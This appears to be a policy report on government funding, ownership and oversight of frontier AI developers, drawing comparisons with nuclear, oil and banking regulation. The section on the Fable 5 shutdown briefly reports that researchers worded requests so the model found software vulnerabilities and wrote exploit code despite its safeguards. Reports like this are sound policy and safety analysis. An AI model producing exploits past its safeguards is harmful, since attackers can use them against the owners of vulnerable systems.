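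Trump came back to the subject after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. This model was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On 2 June he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), or Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to build a system for reviewing such models. It works in several steps:

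- Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and choose a threshold score.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
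- The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early, so that they can fix weaknesses in important systems.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. All of it is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security points out that Trump would have needed a law authorizing him to create one, and the order cites none.

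NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that Trump's order provides a better basis for review than Biden's because the government would measure whether a model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. That seems right for hacking, since a capability test would catch an efficiently trained model that falls below a compute threshold. But Trump's order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would escape review if it was mediocre at hacking.

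The order also contains a small subsidy for safety. It directs the budget office to look for existing grant money that could go to applicants developing AI that detects software vulnerabilities, though it sets no amount. This resembles the targeted support that does best in the race model of Jensen and colleagues, but attackers can also use tools that find vulnerabilities.

### How the government took Fable 5 offline

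On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

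The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had worded requests in a way that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter after a day of tense calls. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises Politico's account of those calls, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to persuade Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who regarded Amazon's findings as proof of a national security problem. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the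 administration's version, given publicly by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that officials had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

Both sides agree that the Amazon researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much this would have helped an attacker. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but it named eight of the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing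 body, found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the dispute. The government gave much less detail. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the bypass.

The bypass may not have been the only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The Cairo Review doubts that this was the main motive. If concern about China did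 play a part, Anthropic's tests of Fable addressed only some of the government's concerns, and the company could not have known what evidence would satisfy the government.

The legal argument was also weak. Export law covers the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, even on American soil. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but Fable users receive the model's answers and never see its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also points out that one provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could copy much of a model's ability by training on its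 answers. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The government let a group of American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the price of blocking more harmless programming requests. It also promised to:

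- give the government more access to important new models, and to their safeguards, before release
- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- assign technical staff and a significant amount of compute to government testing and research

In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Lutnick linked the end of the restrictions to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks. The clearest safety conditions that the federal government has placed on a developer therefore came with permission to sell a product rather than a subsidy or contract, and they bound only one company. Anthropic's promises also mean that government testers will partly rely on chips and staff supplied by the company they are testing.

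The episode shows that the government can stop a model within hours, but export control is poorly suited to this purpose. It restricts access by nationality, and American criminals can misuse a model too. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept Fable running for every American without fixing the bypass. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparably capable models.

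### Has voluntary review become a licence?

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that review is now voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. The argument is weakest on developers' motives. OpenAI described its limited launch as part of its continuing work with the government, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it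 would have refused if Anthropic's models had stayed online. But a developer that gets such a request now has to consider that refusing could lead to an export control letter, even if no official mentions one.

A licensing system could be good for safety. A few days before he received the letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, provided the law protected companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The American arrangement lacks that protection. The administration finished its framework in August but hadn't published it by 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

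According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies have read the framework but most open-source developers haven't. A small developer might therefore plan a release without knowing what reviewers would object to, while its biggest competitors prepare for the same review months ahead. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

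Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the NSA's test questions would let developers train on them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests the government could instead publish the capabilities that trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. With such criteria, the Fable dispute would have been about whether Amazon's bypass met a published standard.

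### How China steers companies it doesn't own

China's leading AI developers are mostly private, but the state can influence them in many ways without buying them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". It lists registration, national planning, partnerships with state-owned companies, government purchasing and the allocation of compute, and argues that a government with so many tools has little need to seize a developer. Seizure might also drive away the researchers who make a developer valuable.

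Registration gives the Chinese state its most direct control over models. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess a chatbot's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the public. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, including subversion of the state, discrimination and breach of copyright. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

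Companies have to meet this condition before they sell anything, but most of it concerns what a chatbot may say. The standard mentions self-copying models and help with biological weapons only as dangers that developers should watch. The registration rules also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so a developer could train and run a dangerous system without registering it.

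China's central government uses plans to show companies and local officials where support will go. Its "AI Plus" programme, launched in August 2025, aims for AI agents and similar tools to reach 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to The Cairo Review, the five-year plan for 2026–2030 includes government purchases of computing services, a national system for monitoring and distributing computing power, and the evaluation of models. State-owned companies are also under pressure to invest in more computing capacity. Whoever runs that capacity can decide which developers use it and on what terms, which might one day include safety tests.

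For now, the published conditions on government support more often concern developers' choice of suppliers than safety. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some Chinese provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. This encourages developers to stop relying on Nvidia, but the discount doesn't depend on how safely they develop AI.

Cities also pay for computing time directly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing's city government commits 100 million yuan a year to compute subsidies for companies that provide services based on large AI models, and that Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu have similar programmes. Beijing's commitment is about $14 million, or a tenth of what the developer MiniMax alone spent on research compute in roughly a year. It can't pay for a frontier model,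 but it can help small companies adapt existing ones. In the paper's economic model, which leaves out safety, such subsidies benefit consumers only when the costs of compute and data preparation are already fairly low. As with the shipyards, subsidies from many cities could attract weak companies.

Larger sums come as investment. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Local state funds have also bought shares in private developers, including Z.ai, so "steering without ownership" is a slight simplification. A minority stake gives officials another source of information about a company, but they already have stronger means of control, since a developer that ignored them could lose its registration or its access to state-run data centres.

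### The European Union, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

The European Union has the strictest safety law of these governments but few frontier developers. Its main support programme, InvestAI, began in February 2025 to raise €200 billion, about €150 billion of it from private investors. It sets aside €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The French company Mistral is the closest to a European champion. France's state investment bank owns shares in it, and the French armed forces have agreed to use its models.

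Europe's safety conditions apply to anyone who sells in the European market, whether or not they receive government support. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order companies to withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion.

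These powers don't guarantee access to a model that isn't on sale in Europe. The Commission had to negotiate with Anthropic to see Mythos, and confirmed an agreement on 1 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Eleven days later, the American order barred foreigners from using the new version. Washington can prevent European officials from examining an American model, even though they have the power to withdraw it from their market.

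South Korea chooses its national champions through a competition. In August 2025 its science ministry selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to build models that wouldn't depend on foreign ones. It gave the project about 530 billion won ($380 million), much of it as computing time and data, and planned to narrow the field to two. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud, which had used part of a Chinese model. As in earlier East Asian industrial policy, companies that fall short lose their support. The judges mainly rewarded performance and originality, and safety made up at most a small part of the score. The government could easily add a safety test, since it already evaluates and eliminates teams every few months.

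South Korea regulates safety through a separate law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to make any large developer change a release date. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

In the United Arab Emirates, the state acts as investor, builder and customer. Its main AI company, G42, is building a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. MGX, an investment company that G42 founded with an Abu Dhabi state fund, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and reportedly aims to manage $100 billion. Abu Dhabi's government plans to spend 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) from 2025 to 2027 on putting AI into public services.

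For AI safety, the United Arab Emirates relies mainly on a non-binding charter, and the United States sets the strictest conditions on its AI programme. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met security and reporting requirements. American officials mainly wanted to keep the chips away from China. The next time G42 needs chips, the United States could also make the licence conditional on safety tests of the models that G42's customers train.

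### Instruments, sums and safety conditions

| Government | Instrument | Sum | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tax relief, permits and finance for data centres | No published total | None for models |
| United States | Defence contracts, 2025 | Up to $200 million for each of four developers | No published condition on catastrophic risks |
| United States | Reports under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to January 2025 | None | Developers had to report test results but not pass tests |
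| United States | Access before release, from June 2026 | None | Voluntary review of cyber capabilities; details unpublished |
| United States | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | Anthropic blocked the bypass and agreed to more government testing |
| China | National AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | None published |
| China | City of Beijing's compute subsidies | 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year | None known beyond registration |
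| China | Registration of public AI services | None | Tests before release, mostly of content |
| European Union | InvestAI | Target of €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories | AI Act applies separately |
| European Union | AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| South Korea | Competition to build national models | 530 billion won ($380 million) | At most a small part of the score |
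| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Fines of up to 30 million won ($20,000) | Risk assessment and reduction |
| United Arab Emirates | MGX investments and Stargate UAE | MGX target of $100 billion; about $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site, by Epoch AI's estimate | None published for models; American security rules for chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi's spending on AI in public services | 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion), 2025–2027 | Non-binding national charter |

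## What happens to oversight when the state promotes or part-owns the companies it regulates?

A government that judges whether AI developers are safe may also have promised voters that the industry will grow. It may own shares in a developer, want it to beat foreign rivals, or need its models for the army. Any of these gives officials a reason to overlook a danger or punish a company for pointing one out. The best-documented example comes from nuclear power, where one American agency both promoted and regulated reactors for twenty years.

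### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and allowed commercial nuclear power in 1954, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. From then on, the Atomic Energy Commission had to persuade companies to build reactors and also decide whether those reactors were safe. The same commissioners ran both programmes, so a strict safety ruling could set back their own plans.

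This affected what the commission studied and published. In 1965 its researchers estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 45,000 people, and the commission withheld their results until 1973. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor, and most of the water escaped before it could cool the core. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the safety research budget, and it preferred to spend money on its next design. When the commission held hearings on its cooling rules in 1972, some of its own researchers testified that they doubted the rules were adequate.

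By 1974, the NRC recounts, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate the industry. Distrust of the Atomic Energy Commission was slowing new plants, which gave supporters a practical reason to agree. The 1973 oil embargo had also made energy research urgent, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) presented the change partly as a way to manage federal programmes more efficiently. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. According to Wellock and Boyle's (2025) official history, two new agencies opened the following January: the NRC to regulate, and an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

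The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no reactors to promote, and with its own research office it no longer needed a developer's permission to study a safety problem. But most of its staff came from the old Atomic Energy Commission and kept their habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. It also found that the agency paid far more attention to licensing new plants than to the safety of those already running.

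Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but never for reactors that nobody builds. American reactor orders collapsed in the years after the split, but demand for electricity was also growing more slowly and interest rates were high, so regulation explains only part of the fall. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and a month later he fired one of its commissioners. Separating the two agencies by law doesn't stop a later government from pushing the regulator back towards promotion.

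The US Commerce Department now has a mix of roles in AI that resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's in nuclear power. It promotes American business, enforces export controls and holds the government's shares in the chipmaker Intel. It also houses CAISI, which tests frontier models. The resemblance is only partial, because CAISI can't license or block a model. But if its testers found a leading American model too dangerous to sell, they would be reporting to a department that is also responsible for promoting its sale.

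### Shares in Intel and OpenAI

In August 2025, the government took shares in Intel at $20.47 each in return for $8.9 billion in factory grants that it had promised but not yet paid. This gave it the 9.9% stake that Tom's Hardware reports. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The deal also cancelled the government's right to reclaim earlier grants or share in profits from the projects they paid for. The government therefore gained an interest in Intel's share price and gave up some of its means of holding Intel to its promises.

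Officials then discussed doing something similar with AI developers. Trump confirmed in June 2026 that his administration was talking to OpenAI about a stake, and said the public would essentially become a partner in AI's growth. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested the idea to the administration in 2025. The Financial Times reported in early July that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund, and the plan was for other developers to do the same. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American.

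Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. This was more than hypothetical, because OpenAI was still waiting for government clearance to release GPT-5.6 widely when the Financial Times report appeared. Altman had raised the idea of a government stake a year earlier, so the offer was probably not a response to that review. Even so, a company shouldn't negotiate a gift to the officials reviewing its product. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker considers whether Altman wanted to win over Trump or secure government contracts.

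A small stake would add little to the government's financial interest in a company. The government already takes 21% of profits in tax, and owning 5% of what is left would raise its total claim to about 25%. Governments also restrict smoking even though they earn a great deal from tobacco taxes. A stake differs from a tax mainly when the government owns part of one developer but not of its rivals. If it owned part of OpenAI and customers moved to a competitor, tax revenue might stay the same while its shares lost value, so it would have a reason to treat the competitor more strictly. A fund that held 5% of every developer would largely remove this bias, but the government would still have a reason to be lenient with all of them.

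Paying dividends to the public would also give officials a political reason to protect AI companies' profits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* notes that the proposed fund follows the example of Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly share of the state's oil wealth. After Alaska's governor roughly halved the payment in 2016, his successor won office promising to restore it. An official who wanted to delay a profitable AI model might likewise face voters who object to a smaller dividend.

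In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take 50% of the leading AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, which would require a return of about 5%. The government would also get voting shares and board seats, with power to block decisions, according to the Free Press Journal. This would give the state far more control than OpenAI's plan, but also a claim on about 60% of the companies' profits, counting tax.

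Neither plan has gone far. In July the OpenAI talks were still very preliminary, and Anthropic, Google and Meta had not said whether they would take part. No agreement appears to have followed. OpenAI's plan would probably need approval from Congress, and Sanders's bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### How France and Germany shielded their AI companies

A government can have a stake in a company's success without owning much of it. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had no special rules for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament voted to add some in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. The national governments also had to agree, and by October they were discussing stricter duties for the most powerful models.

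In November, French, German and Italian officials rejected binding rules on the models themselves. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed regulating uses of AI instead. Developers would publish a description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first.

France and Germany each had a company that the rules might hurt. In Paris, Mistral was about seven months old, and France's state investment bank had invested in its first funding round. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and held shares in it. He had also helped organise a letter, signed by more than 150 business leaders, against the Parliament's rules. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had just announced more than $500 million in funding from companies including Bosch and SAP, and the economy minister had celebrated the news. Both developers argued that the law should cover what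 people do with a model, because a model by itself is only a general tool.

This argument has some merit, because a small developer can't foresee every use of its model and heavy paperwork favours large competitors. But rules that cover only how a model is used place the main duties on customers, who can't see how it was trained or change how it works. These rules also don't cover dangers that arise at the developer before anyone uses the product. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, since both governments were already worried about depending on American companies.

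The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. The stricter duties on testing and risk apply only to the most capable models, in practice those above the law's compute threshold. GPT-4 was above the threshold, and nothing that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released came close. The two companies failed to keep binding rules out of the law, but at first the expensive ones applied to their American rivals rather than to them.

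Three days after the deal, President Macron still complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. The governments approved the law unanimously in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard the company described as Europe's independent alternative. Aleph Alpha gave up competing to build the largest models within the year.

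The governments backing national champions could not decide this alone, because they needed the agreement of the Parliament and of other countries with no developer to protect. In a single country, the officials who support a champion and those who regulate it usually answer to the same cabinet.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025. The contract forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and surveillance law did not anticipate what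 AI could do.

The dispute escalated at a meeting on 24 February 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the armed forces and the second implied that it was essential to them.

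Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In March the department formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post, officials then had up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Because each law sends challenges to a different court, Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington.

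In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, without giving it a fair chance to respond, and she struck down the wider bans. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude. The government conceded that the model was no riskier than any other whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Lin also made clear that the department could choose another supplier. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the government said it would appeal.

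On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Notice & Comment.

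Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November the court had not ruled on the petition. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

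In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, which is that the armed forces can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Most people would also prefer elected officials to decide how a country fights. Anthropic could, in principle, alter each new version of Claude before delivering it, but any other developer could do the same with its own model. The department could have dealt with its concern by ending the contract.

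The threat to oversight comes from the wider penalties. A regulator depends on developers to report what their models can't do safely, and here the government tried to cut off a company that had done so. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, other developers have a reason to keep similar doubts to themselves. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Competition among developers thus helps a government customer avoid safety limits, because it needs only one company that will accept its terms.

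### When a company expects a rescue

Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $1 billion and prevent a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost it $30 billion. The expected loss is $1.5 billion, so the developer pays for the precaution. If it expects the state to cover half the loss, its own expected loss falls to $750 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it is better off taking the risk. In general, a company pays for a precaution only if it costs less than *p*(1 − *b*)*L*, where *p* is the probability of disaster that the precaution removes, *L* is the loss and *b* is the share of the loss the company expects the state to cover.

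Banking offers good evidence of this effect. German states and cities guaranteed the debts of their public savings banks until 2005, when the European Commission made them stop. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) found that the banks then took fewer risks, mainly by refusing credit to their riskiest borrowers. The nuclear industry had a similar guarantee from the start. In 1957 Congress capped the total liability for a reactor accident at $560 million and promised that the government would pay $500 million of it.

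A company that the state needs to keep in business can also ignore some of a regulator's threats. In 2012 HSBC, a British bank, admitted failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. It paid $1.9 billion, but the US Justice Department did not prosecute. A congressional report later revealed that the department's leaders, fearing the effect on the financial system, had overruled staff who wanted to bring charges. Britain's finance minister had also written to American officials to warn of the danger. The US government could still fine the bank but could not credibly threaten to put it out of business.

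In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, saying that the United States had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed.

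Sacks's argument works if one developer fails because of its own mistakes. It works less well if investors lose confidence in all the developers at once, since the developers share suppliers and lenders and have promised to pay for years of computing. A government stake or the title of national champion would make a rescue more likely, because politicians would have to explain the failure of a company they had backed. Each form of support therefore weakens the threat to shut a developer down, even if the support comes with stricter safety conditions on paper.

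Banking regulators have tried to solve this by planning to keep a bank's essential services running while its shareholders lose their money. This approach may suit AI fairly well, because another company could run a failed developer's models in the same data centres. A regulator with such a plan could threaten the owners without disrupting the hospitals and ministries that use the model. The regulator would still have to check that the new operator could keep the weights secure.

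### What votes and vetoes could add

Supporters of public stakes argue that ownership could also strengthen oversight. A director appointed by the government would hear about a planned training run, a cut in the safety budget or a serious incident without having to ask for a report. The state's votes could matter more than this information. Suppose delaying a model would cost shareholders $5 billion and spare the public $20 billion of expected harm. Private owners who bear little of that harm would release the model, but a state that held most of the votes and counted both sums would delay it.

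The effect of a government stake on oversight depends on its terms. The US government's Intel shares don't come with a board seat, and OpenAI's plan would stop well short of control. Sanders's bill would provide votes and board seats, but the fund's managers might care more about dividends than safety. State-owned plants in other industries haven't reliably followed safety rules better than private ones. American company law also requires directors to act in the company's interest and keep its secrets, so a government director might not be free to warn the regulator unless Congress changed the law.

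A golden share like the one in US Steel gives the government a veto without a profit motive, and the veto could cover safety decisions instead of plant closures. A developer's charter might require the government's consent before the company starts a training run above a certain size, publishes a model's weights or gives an AI system control over the company's research. A veto suits these decisions better than it suits steel, because here the government usually wants to prevent an action, whereas in steel it may want the company to invest in an unprofitable mill, which a veto can't force it to do.

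As at US Steel, much would depend on who held the safety veto. A president who wanted to win the AI race might never use it, or might use it against a company that had criticised him. It would be better held by an independent body with published criteria, but even then it would bind only companies that had accepted it.

### Norway's separation of roles

Norway found large oil fields in the North Sea at the end of the 1960s and wanted a national company to develop them. In 1972 it divided the work among three separate bodies. Statoil, wholly owned by the state, would produce oil. A ministry would set policy and award licences, and a new Petroleum Directorate would collect data and enforce technical and safety rules. The state still owns 67% of Statoil, now called Equinor.

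The government later found that the directorate's duty to keep workers safe conflicted with its duty to help the country get as much value as possible from its oil. In 2004 it moved responsibility for safety to a new Petroleum Safety Authority under the labour ministry. The United States had made much the same change in nuclear power thirty years earlier, but in Norway the state remained the main owner.

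In November 2004, less than a year after the new authority was set up, gas escaped from a Statoil well beneath the Snorre A platform, with more than 200 people on board. An explosion could have destroyed the platform. The authority investigated and published a report that severely criticized Statoil's planning and management. The police fined the company 80 million kroner, about $12 million, which was tiny next to its profits. Still, a public regulator had exposed failures at the state's most valuable company, which seems less likely to have happened if the same officials had been running both the regulator and the company.

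In the United States, a single agency, the Minerals Management Service, sold offshore drilling leases, collected billions of dollars a year in revenue and inspected rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission concluded that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. The government divided the agency's functions among three new bodies.

Separation does not guarantee good oversight, because an independent regulator can still get too close to an industry, whoever owns the companies. Norway's auditor general criticised the Petroleum Safety Authority in 2019 for trusting companies to fix problems without checking that they had, and for being slow to use its strongest penalties. Norway also had foreign oil companies working alongside Statoil, so officials could compare Statoil's practices and costs with theirs. Such comparisons became harder in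 2007, when Statoil merged with its main Norwegian rival and began operating about 80% of the country's production.

Countries that copied Norway have had mixed results. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"*, compared ten oil-producing countries and found that separating the roles worked best where the state had capable officials and real political competition. Nigeria tried to separate them but lacked institutions strong enough to make it work. Angola left most of the roles with its national oil company and managed the industry's growth better than Nigeria did. The study measured the performance of the oil sector as a whole, so it can't show whether Angola's approach was safe. Its finding about capable officials is relevant to AI because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and developers pay them far more than governments do. Even a regulator with a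 separate budget and minister could depend on the companies it inspects, as CAISI's reliance on Anthropic's staff and chips suggests.

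## What do other hazardous industries show about ownership, market pressure and safety?

Norway's safety authority publicly criticised a state-owned company. American environmental regulators oversee thousands of publicly owned plants and seem to punish them slightly less than private ones, even though the public plants break the rules more often. Nuclear reactors, weapons factories and wartime shipyards provide some evidence on two other pressures, competition and urgency.

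### Public and private plants under the same rules

Theories of regulation usually assume that the regulated party is a private company. Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, were pessimistic about regulating another part of the government. Penalties have less force against a public agency, and an agency with allies in the legislature can ask for an exemption. They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", so people who want stricter regulation might have to leave daily management to private companies.

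The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, became the standard example. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped it from completing the Tellico Dam because the dam threatened an endangered fish. The next year, Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act.

Cases like this can't show whether public bodies generally behave worse than private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared the two under two American laws that apply to both. For the Clean Air Act, it used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11% of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them public. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, about 89% of them public. The comparison controlled for differences between states and years, and for factors such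 as a plant's size, its past violations and local poverty.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean air rule in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
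| Fine after a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
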